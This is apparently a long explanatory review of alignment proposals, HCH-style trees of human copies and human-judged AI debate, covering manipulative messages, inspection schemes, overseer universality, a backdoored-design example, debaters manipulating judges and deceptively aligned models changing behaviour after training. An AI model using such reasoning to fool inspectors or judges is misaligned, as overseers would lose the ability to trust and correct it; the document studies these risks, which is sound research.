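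Hugh could be misled by trying hard to keep an open mind. Suppose he suspects that he is approaching a philosophical question in the wrong way and asks his copies for anything that might change his mind. He will get whatever a large number of copies are most likely to pass on, which may have little to do with whether it is true.

Ordinary research arguably has the same weakness. Scientists also pass messages to each other and to their later selves, and fashions spread among them. If such patterns would ruin the work of a tree of AI researchers, they may ruin the work of real ones too. But a person remembers far more from one day to the next than fits into a written reply, and real researchers differ from each other, so an argument that captivates one may not persuade another. Collman points out that a real system would probably imitate a group of researchers with software and outside advice,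 rather than one man. Udell thought that such a group might be better at resisting dangerous ideas. That would help with both conversions and attractors, at least until the members of the group start to think alike.

### An equation with too many solutions

The "universal answer", from cousin_it, is a text that every reader repeats. It is an extreme case of a self-reproducing message and one of the unwanted solutions to the equation that defines HCH.

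Yudkowsky's fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* has a scene that illustrates the problem. Harry can send a note back in time, and he wants to find the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to read the note from his future self and multiply the two numbers on it. If the product is right, he will send back the same numbers, and if it is wrong, he will send back the next pair on his list. He reasons that only the right pair, 397 and 457, makes a consistent loop. But the note says "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting, and it frightens him so much that he sends back a copy, which makes this loop consistent too.

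The mathematics of HCH is similar. Let T be a table with a reply to every possible message. Hugh receives a message, looks up anything he likes in T, and writes an answer. His answers to all possible messages form a new table, F(T), and T is a solution if F(T) = T. There may be many solutions or none. For example, if Hugh looks up the message he received and always writes something different from the reply in T, no table is a solution.

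In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Richard_Kennaway suggested that Hugh should only ask questions "smaller" than the one he received, in an ordering where no chain of ever smaller questions can go on forever. There is then only one solution, provided Hugh always responds in the same way to the same replies. He answers the smallest questions alone, so their answers are the same in every solution. The answers to the next smallest questions depend only on those answers, so they are also the same in every solution, and the same reasoning applies to all the rest.

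Without a rule like this, we can't predict what the solutions might include. cousin_it suggested one might be a machine irrationally committed to the view that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. cousin_it also asked whether an approximation to HCH would arrive at the right solution. Christiano replied that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

This problem could also affect training, since the model helps to produce the answers it has to imitate. If the model gave the universal answer to every question, it would already match Hugh, and training wouldn't correct it. A model that starts with random answers is very unlikely to do this at first, but it could drift towards a milder version. Hugh is easier to imitate when he is predictable, so if training rewards a model for the effect of its replies on him, the model may learn to push him towards stock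 responses.

A universal answer isn't necessarily deceptive in the strict sense, because it can be a solution even if nothing selected it for the false beliefs it causes. But it is certainly manipulation, and a user would be no better off than if it were deception.

### Programs that run on people

A tree could also deceive its users while everyone in it keeps his values and does his job properly. Yudkowsky explains how with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and produces a conversation in Chinese by following written rules for handling pieces of paper. Searle argued that neither the man nor the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese, but then the man has no say in what it talks about. If the room orders a meal, his taste in food has no effect on the order. Similarly, honest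 people who carry out the steps of a program don't make the program honest. Letting them depart from the rules when they see fit wouldn't help much, because they don't know what the program is doing, so they can't tell which departures would improve it.

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on what a large group of well-meaning agents would look like in practice. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

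An extreme version replaces the people's judgement with a lookup table. Suppose a team of safety researchers writes down 100 million questions and, for each one, lists what to ask next and how to combine the replies. A clerk who gets a question finds its row and follows the instructions. For the yearly maintenance cost of a driverless line, the instructions are to ask for the cost of track, trains and staff, add them up, and increase the total by a fifth. The replies are 30, 50 and 20 million, which total 100 million, so the clerk reports 120 million. He may assume that the extra 20 million allows for inflation. If A is driverless and B isn't, the city has a false reason to prefer B, though none of the clerks has lied or made a mistake.

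Whether this is deception depends on how the extra fifth got into the table. If the researchers misjudged the cost of driverless trains, it is an honest error. But a computer might have produced the table by trying millions of versions and keeping the ones whose answers got the best ratings. The extra fifth may then be there because people who believed the inflated figure gave higher ratings, in which case the system is deceptive even though nobody in it is.

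A table that covered all human reasoning would be far too long to write down. It is more realistic to give a person a manual on how to break up questions and train him to follow it. A translator can likewise learn to put any ten-word English sentence into German, though nobody could print all the translations. Unlike a table, a person can notice a misprint and may refuse an instruction that looks wrong. But the more closely he follows the manual, the less his own honesty matters and the more the result depends on whoever wrote it.

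Doing without a manual isn't obviously safer. A worker doing small tasks on a site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with only a question and a few minutes to think, has to use his own judgement, so his good intentions matter more. He may also hand the work to a program he shouldn't trust, because its answers are plausible and nobody has warned him about it.

Yudkowsky doubts that a tree could do very difficult work without such programs. His example is Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses curvature information without writing out all the second derivatives. He imagines people who know only arithmetic in the morning and can get no further than algebra by evening. He doesn't see how any number of them could invent this method unless they were in effect running an AI they didn't understand, each acting as "an immortal dog" trained to operate the machine.

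In his replies, which MIRI printed within the essay, Christiano concedes that well-meaning people can carry out a misaligned search, and "then we're back to square one". But he denies that combining people is enough to cause this. He thinks misalignment comes from specific pressures, so he hopes to start with agents who aren't running any dangerous search and combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing one. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far people can break up difficult thinking, and he wants to resolve this by finding simple tasks on which they expect different results and trying them.

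Forbidding the copies to run programs they don't understand would rule out the worst cases, but it might also rule out much of what makes HCH worth having. Limiting them to simple arithmetic would likewise make the tree safe but not very useful. Even if every copy understood his own task, the tree could still go wrong, just as large companies do things that no sensible person in them would have chosen, although most of their employees understand their own jobs. So a program running on honest people seems a more serious danger than a magic sentence or a bad solution to an equation. It doesn't need a rare event to set it off, and it becomes more likely as people ask the tree for things that Hugh couldn't work out himself.

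## Can the tree be built to catch its own deceivers?

Udell thinks people can deal with adversarial questions by giving Hugh a rulebook, keeping the messages between copies short, and having some copies inspect the work of others. Each of these changes makes the tree slower or less useful, but Udell accepts that because he would rather the tree refuse a dangerous question than explore it and return a corrupted answer.

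### A rulebook for Hugh

With a rulebook, Hugh still answers questions, but within limits the trainers set in advance. The rules might forbid open-ended computer searches for answers, which Udell considers the most likely source of text that corrupts people. He might also have to reply "unable to safely answer this question" to anything about politics or decision theory. A model trained on his answers should then learn the limits too.

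This seems to require the trainers to foresee every danger. Udell replies that the rules can be broad. Nobody has to know which political argument would convert Hugh if he never considers any, and a ban on open-ended searches covers many strange texts that nobody has thought of. Udell also argues that people have historically produced few texts that turn readers against their own goals. Ordinary human thinking therefore probably doesn't lead to such texts often, but there is no similar record for computer searches.

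For a tree of modest size, the historical argument is stronger than it may look. The ten-level tree amounts to about three million person-years, and the world's eight billion people live through that many every three or four hours. But they don't spend those hours following one question wherever it leads, and the argument provides little evidence about much larger trees.

Broad rules also prevent a lot of useful work. In the transit example, somebody has to decide how much a cost in thirty years should count today, and whose street should have the noise. These are political questions. If Hugh refuses them all, the city gets no recommendation, and if he answers only the ones that seem harmless, he has to judge for himself which ones are.

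Wei Dai said that Udell was overselling his safeguards. Dai asked whether the plan meant giving up hope that moral and social progress could keep up with technology, since a tree that helps with engineering but refuses political questions would widen the gap. Udell said he thought it did, at least for now. He thought people reason hopelessly badly about politics, so the tree should do the kinds of research they are good at and help build a better AI system, which could take on politics later. His position is consistent, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the tree's inventions in the meantime.

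Decision theory gave Udell more trouble. Dai pointed out that such questions can arise from a rival's threat or a possible partner's offer of a deal, as well as from researchers' curiosity, and that the users would have to respond to the threat or offer without the tree's help. Udell hoped the tree could learn what it needed while avoiding the most dangerous areas, as he thought some careful researchers had done, but he himself called this reply inadequate and said the subject needed its own project.

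Dai also asked about a rival who uses AI to find a harmless-looking message that would corrupt the tree. Rules can stop Hugh from running that search but not the rival. Udell answers that no such rival would have access to HCH. For that to hold, the tree has to be careful about everything it reads. He imagines Hugh working in an office with a library and no internet connection. Even then, getting one document into the library might be all the access a rival needs.

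Collman doubted that a trained model would keep to the rules. The training examples show Hugh obeying them when he had no very strong reason not to. They don't settle what a model should do when it has a stronger reason to break a rule than Hugh ever had, and some models will break it. Collman added that Hugh ought to break any fixed set of rules in some cases, so we may not even want a model that always obeys them. Udell agreed that this was difficult, and had come to think that iterated amplification depends on trainers already having very powerful tools for inspecting models.

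### Six common words

A limit on message length may stop Hugh from sending the whole of a dangerous text to the copy above him, though he can still be converted by one he finds in his own research. William Saunders, an alignment researcher, reported in 2018 that Christiano thought only very short messages were sure to be safe, about six common English words, which is the length of "How much would the tunnel cost?"

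Udell found this plausible and suggested that readers recall the shortest argument that ever changed their minds about a moral question. Nobody could test the guess exhaustively. A vocabulary of 3,000 common words allows 3,000⁶ six-word messages, or about 7 × 10²⁰. If all 1,111,111,111 people in the ten-level tree read one message a second nonstop, they would need around 21,000 years to read them all.

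A more practical difficulty, as Collman pointed out, is that a message only has to start a conversation. A copy who receives the six-word message "Ask what we owe the unborn" can ask, read a six-word reply and ask again. After ten replies, he has read sixty words on the subject. The limit slows conversion and gives him more chances to stop, but conversion is still possible.

Short messages also make the tree much larger. The Hugh who compares construction costs can no longer send up "A will cost a fifth more to build, mainly because of the tunnels under the old town, but the estimate is shaky." He has to split this into pieces for other copies to reassemble. Udell describes this as moving work out of each person's head and spreading it over more people, who each see less of the whole. Dai objected that Udell left out several hard problems with the approach that Saunders had described.

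Limiting the length of messages makes the people more like clerks following a lookup table. Someone who receives six words and sends back six words needs a procedure for combining them, and he sees too little to notice if the procedure is doing something he would object to. So the limit protects the tree from a convert who could persuade others, but makes it easier for honest people to carry out a harmful program without noticing.

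### Copies who inspect copies

Udell's remaining safeguard, which he calls "thought policing", assigns a second copy to inspect each worker. The inspector reads the full record of the worker's research and looks for signs that the worker has changed sides. If the inspector finds any, the tree discards the work. Udell estimates that this would roughly double the cost. That might be feasible for a tree that already has a billion copies of Hugh, though no company could afford an inspector for every employee.

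Inspection would catch the convert who raises a construction cost by a third if the record shows his sources and the figure doesn't follow from them. It would be less likely to catch one who truthfully reports eleven breakdowns but never looks up what happened afterwards, because the inspector would have to notice a search that the convert didn't make.

The inspector also has to read whatever converted the worker. He is another copy of Hugh, so he probably has the same weaknesses, and if the text converts him too, he will approve the work. Saunders suggested to Udell that AI systems could screen questions for Hugh by debating whether each one was too manipulative for him to look at. Collman replied that a debater wins by saying whatever persuades the judge, so the judge would need protection from the same kind of manipulation.

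None of this helps with the faithful Hugh who answers "Lyon" because he thinks the lie is right. An inspector with the same values will probably accept his reasons.

### Knowing everything the deceiver knows

Even a very clever overseer can miss something. Suppose a program writes a story and copies most of it from an obscure novel. To catch the copying, the overseer would have to find that novel among millions, and being a better critic wouldn't help much. He would catch it easily if he knew everything the program knew, including the story's source.

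Christiano calls an overseer universal if it knows everything that any simpler computation can be said to know. He gave a preliminary definition in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), which starts from the question of what it means for a program to know something.

For the overseer, Christiano uses the simplest method, which is to ask a question and treat the answer as the overseer's belief. The program may not answer questions, or may hide what it knows, so he allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behaviour. If a chess program gives up a pawn to gain time, we can assume it is trying to win and infer how much it thinks a pawn is worth. If a program prints 1 for a prime number and would have printed 0 if the number weren't prime, we can say it knows the number is prime.

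A method is unreasonable if it does the hard work itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's last theorem is true, but anyone who credits it with a proof is supplying the proof themselves. Christiano has no precise test for which methods are unreasonable, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

He then defines what it means for one set of beliefs to dominate another. Being right more often about everything is too much to ask, since even an excellent forecaster will sometimes do worse than a lucky fool. Instead, the definition depends on whom we would trust. The overseer's beliefs dominate the program's if

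𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every X and every suitable Φ. The symbols mean the following.

- 𝔼 stands for our own expectations, so 𝔼[X] is our best estimate of X.
- 𝔼¹ stands for the overseer's expectations, and 𝔼² for the ones we ascribe to the program.
- X is any quantity that stays within fixed bounds. It can be the value of a design, or it can be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false.
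- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is some information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the overseer puts the cost near 100 million and the program puts it near 120 million". It has to be simple to define and "open in the product topology". This means that whenever the information is true, we could confirm it from a finite number of the estimates, each known to within some margin.
- The vertical bar means "given that".

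Whatever we learn about the overseer's and the program's beliefs, our best estimate of X is the same as our best estimate of what the overseer thinks X is. So learning that the program disagrees with the overseer doesn't make us trust the overseer less.

No single overseer can dominate every program, because somebody can always write a more sophisticated one. Christiano therefore lets the overseer's resources depend on the program C, and writes the overseer as A[C]. He calls a family of such overseers "ascription universal" if, for every program C, A[C] dominates every set of beliefs that we can reasonably ascribe to C. Ideally, the overseer would need only slightly more computing than the program. Christiano hopes, in one version, that a tree with a budget of kn dominates any tree with a budget of n, where k is a constant.

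### A computer with a backdoor

Christiano gives the example of a program that designs a computer with a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take it over. Suppose a program offers the city two designs for the computer that will run its trains. The plain design is worth 10 points. The fast one seems to be worth 12, but the program has built in a backdoor that makes it worth −100.

An overseer who doesn't know about the backdoor scores the fast design at 12 and chooses it. Let X be the true value of the fast design, and let Φ be the information that the overseer's estimate of X is about 12 and the program's is about −100. Given Φ, we would accept the program's estimate because the program made the design, so the left side of the equation, our own estimate of X, would be about −100. The right side, our estimate of what the overseer thinks, is about 12. The sides differ, so this overseer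 doesn't dominate the program.

For the equation to hold, we have to trust the overseer's estimate even after hearing the program's. An overseer who knows everything the program knows about the backdoor meets this condition, but he also scores the fast design at −100 and chooses the plain one. The trick works only if the program knows something the overseer doesn't. If the program's reward is the overseer's score, the program also does better by offering the plain design.

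Christiano says only that we wouldn't expect the trick to succeed, which is weaker than a guarantee that it will fail. A program might act on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be right. Someone who tries out a vast number of programs in search of one that fools the overseer may well find one. To address this, Christiano treats the whole process, including the search, as the computation that the overseer has to dominate.

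That matters for the clerks whose table inflates the cost of driverless trains by a fifth. If a computer tried millions of tables and kept the best rated, we can reasonably say that the search contained the information that inflated figures get better ratings, even though it would be odd to say that the table knows why the extra fifth is there. An overseer who studied only the finished table could miss this. The same applies to a conspiracy theory that spreads through the tree because Hugh finds it easy to believe. Nobody designed it, but Christiano wants a universal overseer to dominate whatever beliefs we can ascribe to that kind of selection among ideas.

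The definition doesn't remove the worry that a faithful Hugh might lie for a good cause. It treats the overseer's answers as the overseer's beliefs, so an HCH that knows the capital of France is Paris but answers "Lyon" counts as believing it is Lyon. If we think such lies are likely, we won't trust HCH's answers, and the equation fails. So universality requires the overseer to be both honest and well informed, and we would need some other reason to think HCH is honest.

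Defining all this by our own trust also has awkward consequences. In the comments on Christiano's essay, a reader asked about a random number that the observer has just thought of. An overseer that doesn't know the number can't match the observer's estimate of it, so strictly speaking an overseer must know every fact the observer knows to dominate anything. Christiano agreed that he would like a definition without this requirement. An overseer could also satisfy the condition by winning our trust with convincing but invalid arguments.

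### Could a tree of people know that much?

Christiano is hopeful that some version of HCH could be universal, and he works through the kinds of program it would have to understand. In his first three examples, a search tries many programs and keeps one that has predicted well.

A program might predict how poker hands will turn out from the rules of poker and the premise that Bob's eyes twitch more when he is lying. If the tree can see the records of past games, it can make the same deductions and test the premise with Bayes' theorem. If the premise gives each of twenty observed outcomes a probability of 80 per cent, and Hugh would otherwise have given each 50 per cent, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of (0.8/0.5)²⁰, or about 12,000. If Hugh had given the premise one chance in a thousand, he should now think it is about twelve times as likely to be true as false.

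A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder to understand. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but as the positions and speeds of atoms. The tree needs a way to translate that into facts about the people. Christiano hopes that finding one would be little harder than finding the simulation, since the simulation had to explain facts about people to be useful.

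Some programs reason in ways nobody would think of. Christiano imagines one that forecasts the stock market by filling in a grid of numbers. It considers only grids that meet certain constraints, picks the one whose determinant has the largest logarithm, and reads the forecast off one corner. Suppose the number in row 3, column 5 is the probability that two particular statements about the economy are both true. The grid then represents beliefs, but nobody has labelled the rows. Christiano thinks a good enough reasoner could work out the labels, because the right ones would explain both the constraints and the successful forecasts. He calls this "pretty speculative", and he worries most about programs that work without an intelligible reason.

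He is less worried about his fourth example, a program that designs other programs. A new program may have no record of good predictions yet. But if the overseer understands the designer, it understands why the designer predicts that the new program will work, and can start from that explanation.

The tree would have to do all this while protecting Hugh from dangerous messages, and these aims conflict. Christiano doesn't think HCH would be universal if the copies could receive any message, because people behave badly when given sufficiently strange inputs. So he wants to limit the inputs to a set small enough for Hugh to handle sensibly but rich enough for the tree to understand everything. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot at once. An editor may recognise a forged letter by its style after reading two pages, but she couldn't do so from any series of six-word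 extracts.

A tree of people who see only short messages therefore lacks some of our knowledge, so we can't consider it universal. We could ask whether it would seem universal to somebody who also lacked that knowledge, but a commenter saw no reason to trust that person's opinion. In reply, Christiano imagined convincing you that you would expect an AI system to be safe if you didn't know much chemistry. He thinks you should be fairly happy with that, although the system might still cause a disaster that any chemist would have predicted.

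Nobody has proved that any such tree is universal. Christiano thinks none of his suggestions would be enough for systems people could really build, and that further ideas would be needed.

### Staying ahead of the deceivers

In *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019), Christiano uses universality to design a better inspection. He worries about enormous trees, with perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ people, in which ideas compete for attention. This competition could be much fiercer than the natural selection that produced humans, and it might produce a consequentialist (a process that chooses actions for their results) with aims that nobody in the tree shares.

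1. The tree answers the question and keeps a record of all the messages.
2. A team of copies looks for the best argument that something in the record is wrong.
3. The team considers that argument and decides whether to reject the work. The check takes place three times, and the majority decides.
4. If the majority rejects the work, the user gets a special symbol in place of an answer.

The inspectors' own helpers go through the same kind of check. When doing the work, Hugh normally trusts the replies that come up to him, but an inspector treats the record as something an enemy may have written.

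Christiano relies on universality, not just on telling the inspectors to be careful. A deceptive process that plans to corrupt the tree must in some sense know why its plan will work, for instance which argument Hugh can't resist. If the inspectors know everything the process knows, they know that too and can reject its work.

The majority vote then deals with inspectors who go wrong by chance. Suppose one piece of work in a million goes bad, and a check takes ten times as much effort and so has ten times the risk, or one in 100,000. The chance that at least two out of three checks go bad is about

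3 × (1/100,000)² = 3 in 10 billion.

Voting works better here than on the original question because the inspectors only have to say yes or no. But with three checks, the inspection takes thirty times as much effort as the work, while Udell expected his inspection to take about the same.

The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If a record contains a text that converts every copy of Hugh who reads it, all three checks fail together and voting achieves nothing. Christiano appears to hope that a hostile process can't be everywhere, because it has to run on people who are mostly still loyal. Inspectors could then examine parts of the record that are too small to contain the whole process. This would work only if the harm is still visible in such small parts, and in the case of the clerks' table, none of the clerks could see it.

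Christiano expects deliberate protection to improve relative to accidental dangers as the tree grows. According to Udell, he reasons that people who use computing power specifically to catch deceivers will use it more efficiently than a tree that produces deceivers only as a by-product. Udell finds this a good argument, and it does seem good when the deceivers arise by accident. But a converted copy who wants to convert others acts deliberately, as does a rival who searches for harmful messages from outside. Both sides are then making a deliberate effort, so the inspectors need to know at least as much as the people trying to fool them. Universality was supposed to provide that knowledge.

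Dai's more basic doubt is whether human reasoning is reliable enough to build on. He cites the overconfidence of almost everyone on almost every subject, and Newcomb's problem, in which a very accurate predictor lets you take either both of two boxes or only the closed one. The open box contains a thousand dollars. The closed box contains a million if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Most professional decision theorists would take both boxes, which Dai considers a mistake, though others have defended that choice for decades. Whichever side is right, many people who have thought about the problem for most of their careers have got it wrong.

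At least those people can see that they disagree. In a tree of one man's copies, all the copies might give the same wrong answer, and the inspectors would miss the error. Dai once asked how future historians would finish a sentence that admits human reasoning seems very unreliable and then continues, "HCH was a good approximation target for AI because …" He thought AI companies should have to finish that sentence before building on the idea, rather than critics having to show that nobody can.

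## Why might the best play in a human-judged debate look like deception?

In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Collman argues that the best debaters will usually talk about something other than the question, and that the judge will let them win by doing so. One might instead expect the honest debater to win, because Debate gives an opponent the job that Udell gave to inspectors. If Alice tells the judge something false, Bob can win by exposing it. The judge may have good reasons for rewarding a debater who doesn't address the question, or the debater may have manipulated him, and the verdict will look the same either way.

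Collman wanted to work out what instructions a judge should get. He came to think that how the judge will act matters more, and that the judge will do whatever the debaters can persuade him to do.

### What is 2 + 2?

In Collman's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob instead describes something people could start doing today to reduce the risk of human extinction and bring aligned AI closer. He also argues convincingly that, by the judge's own values, a win for Bob would be best for the world. The judge's instructions are to select the response that best answers the question, but Collman expects the judge to select Bob's.

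His reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. The judge cares about consequences. When enough is at stake, he will do what seems best for the world, whatever his instructions say.
2. His verdict has consequences, because training makes the debaters more likely to repeat whatever won.
3. Under optimal play there is always a lot at stake, because debaters that good have extremely valuable things to tell us.
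4. The most valuable thing that fits into an answer usually has nothing to do with the question.

A debater who ignores the question will therefore usually beat one who answers it, and two optimal debaters will both ignore it.

The original instructions from Irving and colleagues make it easier for a judge to choose Bob, because they favour the most useful true statement. Bob's plan is far more useful than "4", so if it is also true, the judge could choose it and claim to have followed the instructions exactly. Under Collman's version, which mentions the question, a judge who chose Bob would have to break a rule.

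There is a little evidence that people in the judge's position don't always do what a scheme's designers intended. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple method for checking an AI model's answers seemed to help. They suggest that the people doing the checking often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't, and that this probably contributed to the good results. But those people were taking a shortcut, and nobody has shown that judges break the rules on principle, as Collman's judge does.

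### Why choose Bob if you can read both answers?

A commenter told Collman that he would probably name "4" as the correct answer and still be very interested in Bob's plan. Collman agreed that the judge can use both answers, whichever wins. The judge chooses Bob to influence what the debaters say next time, not to get the plan, which he already has.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a training scheme in which the human approves one of the answers and so rewards the system that produced it. Rewarding Alice encourages short, correct replies to whatever people ask, while rewarding Bob encourages the debaters to volunteer what people most need to know.

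Another commenter suspected that this required an unusual decision theory, in which the judge chooses what kind of agent to be. If so, one could hire a judge who doesn't think that way. Collman replied with an analogy in which the judge, the debaters and the people asking the questions are all in a burning building, and somebody asks when to have lunch. One debater says there is a fire and the other suggests one o'clock. An ordinary judge will choose the debater who mentioned the fire, because he wants to hear about the next danger too. If he doesn't think of this reason, a debater can supply it.

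Collman doesn't write his argument as a formula, but the judge's choice comes down to something like this. He chooses Bob if

s × (G − L) > c

where s is how far one verdict shifts the debaters' later behaviour, G is what the world would gain if they always volunteered their most valuable information, L is what it would lose if they stopped answering questions directly, and c is what it costs the judge to break his instructions, apart from the effect on training. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one verdict moves the debaters a millionth of the way and that G − L is worth ten billion dollars. Then choosing Bob is worth 10,000 dollars to the world. A judge who would give up more than that to keep his word will choose Alice.

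A small s shrinks both the good a judge's vote for Bob could do and the damage it could do to the training, so he can't dismiss the vote as too small to do any good and also refuse to cast it because it would ruin the training. But a small s also makes his private scruples count for more by comparison, and for a real judge in an ordinary training run, they might easily be enough to stop him from voting for Bob. Collman's conclusion holds only if G is enormous, which optimal play is supposed to ensure.

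### The most valuable thousand characters

If answers could be any length, Bob would write "4" and then describe his plan, and nobody would have to choose between them. Collman therefore assumes a limit of k bits. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so k bits allow 2ᵏ different outputs, and the judge in effect has to decide which of these would do the world most good if it won. If V(x) is the value to the world of choosing output x, the winner is

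x* = the x, among those 2ᵏ outputs, with the highest V(x).

Nothing in this expression refers to the question. Collman's one exception is that a question can save space. If someone asks about 2 + 2, a debater can write "4" instead of "2 + 2 = 4". This could matter if the answer were important but otherwise slightly too long to be worth including.

The argument is weakest in the arithmetic example. With a limit of 1,000 characters, a debater could write "4" and still have 999 left for the plan. Collman guesses that optimal debaters would use no characters on direct answers to most questions, but even a judge with only a slight preference for following the rules would surely give up one character for a direct answer. Space becomes a serious constraint when the answer is long. A proper comparison of the two transit designs might need all 1,000 characters, and the judge would then have to choose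 between an answer and something more important.

Collman's argument is clearer for debaters with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power than for debaters who make the best use of limited knowledge and computing power. But for some judges, he expects it to hold for limited debaters soon after they become useful for answering general questions. Once the system is better than its users at deciding which question to ask, it can often find something more valuable than a direct answer, and the extra value only has to outweigh the judge's reluctance to break the rules.

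He expects the change to be gradual. In the transit example, the debaters might begin by clarifying what the city means by "cost". Later they might answer a slightly better question, such as which design copes best if the population grows, and then add a warning about the city's flood defences. Eventually the warning would take up the whole answer. Since the debaters can give up the direct answer a little at a time, training can reach this point without a sudden jump.

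### Why not wait?

An obvious objection is that the users can get Bob's information later. If the judge follows the rules, the users will get a system that reliably answers questions, and they can then ask it what they most need to know. They would have the plan within days, and a better system as well. This makes G − L in the formula above much smaller, because the users lose only the value of having the plan sooner and of anything they never think to ask about.

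Collman replies that delay loses a great deal. By his rough estimate, the expansion of the universe carries about two stars a second permanently out of our reach, and with them perhaps 10²⁰ lives that people could have lived. He thinks delay in reducing the risk of extinction loses far more, and guesses ten million stars per second, or a thousand for somebody wildly optimistic. He isn't sure of the physics and asks readers whether he has it wrong. Many sensible judges would also refuse to base any decision on lives that might exist around distant stars.

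His argument doesn't depend on those numbers, though. To trust a debate to answer our questions, we have to believe that the debaters usually can't find a compelling reason to do something else. Rejecting Collman's reason is much easier than being confident that a far more capable debater couldn't find a better one.

A debater could also argue for caution, claiming that following the rules will produce a safer and more flexible system and that this is the best way to prevent disasters. Collman thinks this could persuade a judge, but it doesn't necessarily help Alice. If safety matters most, Bob can offer an improvement to the debate rules, which still beats "4".

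The effect on training is a better argument for Alice. If rewarding non-answers would seriously damage the system, the judge has a strong reason not to do it. Collman finds this argument plausible, but thinks it would win only when the non-answer isn't far more valuable than the answer. He also thinks it favours a compromise, in which the judge chooses the direct answer with some probability and the more valuable non-answer the rest of the time. And when the question is as trivial as 2 + 2, Bob can argue that the debaters only need practice at answering important questions.

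Once the debaters ignore questions, their trainers lose an important means of control, because they can no longer change the debaters' behaviour by asking different questions. If the output depends on what the world most needs and not on the question, trainers would have to change the world to change the output. Collman doesn't think training would necessarily stop, because each debate produces new information and the debaters wouldn't keep repeating themselves. But the trainers would no longer decide what the training was about.

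### When the judge believes only true things

Collman expects the debaters to leave most questions unanswered, even assuming that debate otherwise works as its designers hope, so that the judge ends up believing only truths, hears a balanced case and isn't manipulated. The judge can know that 2 + 2 is 4 and still decide that Bob should win, because judging which answer is better is different from deciding which one should win.

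Work on debate usually focuses on what the judge believes. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on using debates between AI systems to supervise them, describes the hope that every answer we rely on will rest on something a person fully understood. Collman's judge could fully understand the basis for an answer and still choose one that addresses a different question from the one asked.

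Choosing non-answers may not even be bad. Collman says that if unlimited training gave us a system that always told us the best thing for improving the world, that would be "a good 'problem'". The commenter who had wanted to choose "4" saw a contradiction. If choosing non-answers is good, there is nothing to worry about, and if it is bad, a rational judge would realise this and not do it. The argument would then depend on the judge being irrational or manipulated, a risk everyone already knew about.

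Collman accepts that the problem arises only if manipulation is possible, but he thinks it always is. He expects every human, and every group of humans, to have inconsistencies that optimal debaters will exploit. A judge who believes that non-answers are generally harmful may also wrongly believe that the case before him is an exception. People also cannot commit in advance to ignoring such arguments.

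He then links ignoring the question to deception. Because a judge will sometimes be right to choose a non-answer, it is harder to spot the cases in which a debater has tricked the judge into choosing one. If good systems often ignore the question, a reply about flood defences to a question about trains is very weak evidence of a trick, though it would be a warning sign if good systems always answered.

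### How much a non-answer tells us

Bayes' theorem shows how large this effect can be. All the numbers here are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured any of them. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is misaligned, and that a misaligned system would ignore the question 40 per cent of the time. The investigator asks something and gets a non-answer. The probability that the system is misaligned is now

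(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × a)

where a is how often an aligned system ignores the question.

If aligned systems give a non-answer 1 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.040 ÷ 0.049, or about 82 per cent. One non-answer has turned a mild suspicion into a strong one, and most people would shut the system down and investigate. If aligned systems give a non-answer 30 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.040 ÷ 0.310, or about 13 per cent, so the same non-answer gives the investigator hardly any more reason for concern than before. At 40 per cent, the non-answer carries no information and the probability stays at 10 per cent.

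Asking more questions helps, but slowly. Suppose the investigator asks 100 questions and gets 40 non-answers, exactly the rate expected of a misaligned system. If aligned systems ignore 30 per cent of questions and the responses are independent, the probability of misalignment rises only to about 52 per cent. Two non-answers in a row would raise it above 99 per cent if aligned systems ignored only 1 per cent of questions.

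Even this slow method works only if somebody knows the 30 per cent figure. To measure it, the investigator would need systems already known to be aligned, and if people could identify those, they wouldn't need the test. A misaligned system might also lower its own rate to 30 per cent, and then counting would never expose it.

The calculation leaves out what the non-answer says, which could be much more informative. The city can check a warning about flood defences by sending an engineer. Collman thinks a system that offered many important ideas, each easy to test at low risk, would be great even if it did little to show that they were true. But he sees a danger in how debaters would present them. At every step, a debater can either support an earlier claim or add a valuable new one. It will support each claim only until further support is worth less to the judge than the next claim. The judge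 could end up with a transcript full of astonishing proposals, none of them well supported. If debaters gain more by adding proposals, they may have no reason to check that an experiment that looks safe really is.

Ignoring the question also gives a dishonest debater more ways to win. Trainers might have found a narrow class of questions on which honest answers reliably win, or on which a wrong answer could do little harm. Asking only those questions doesn't protect them if a debater can answer one about train timetables with a plan for reorganising the world's governments. The debater can say whatever suits the judge's weaknesses, and Collman suspects that many judges have a weakness for plans to save the world.

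Another layer of oversight doesn't obviously solve this. Bob then has to find an exception that persuades both the judge and the overseers. As long as some exceptions are justified, the overseers can't reject them all.

A commenter asked what the debaters would do after training, and thought they would keep ignoring questions out of habit. Collman expected them to stop if they knew training was over and their only good argument had been about its effects, because a system clever enough to answer difficult questions should be able to adapt. On his view, a perfectly honest debater might behave differently after training. A deceptively aligned model would do the same, so a change in behaviour when training ends would also be weaker evidence against a system.

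### Hiding the answer, binding the judge

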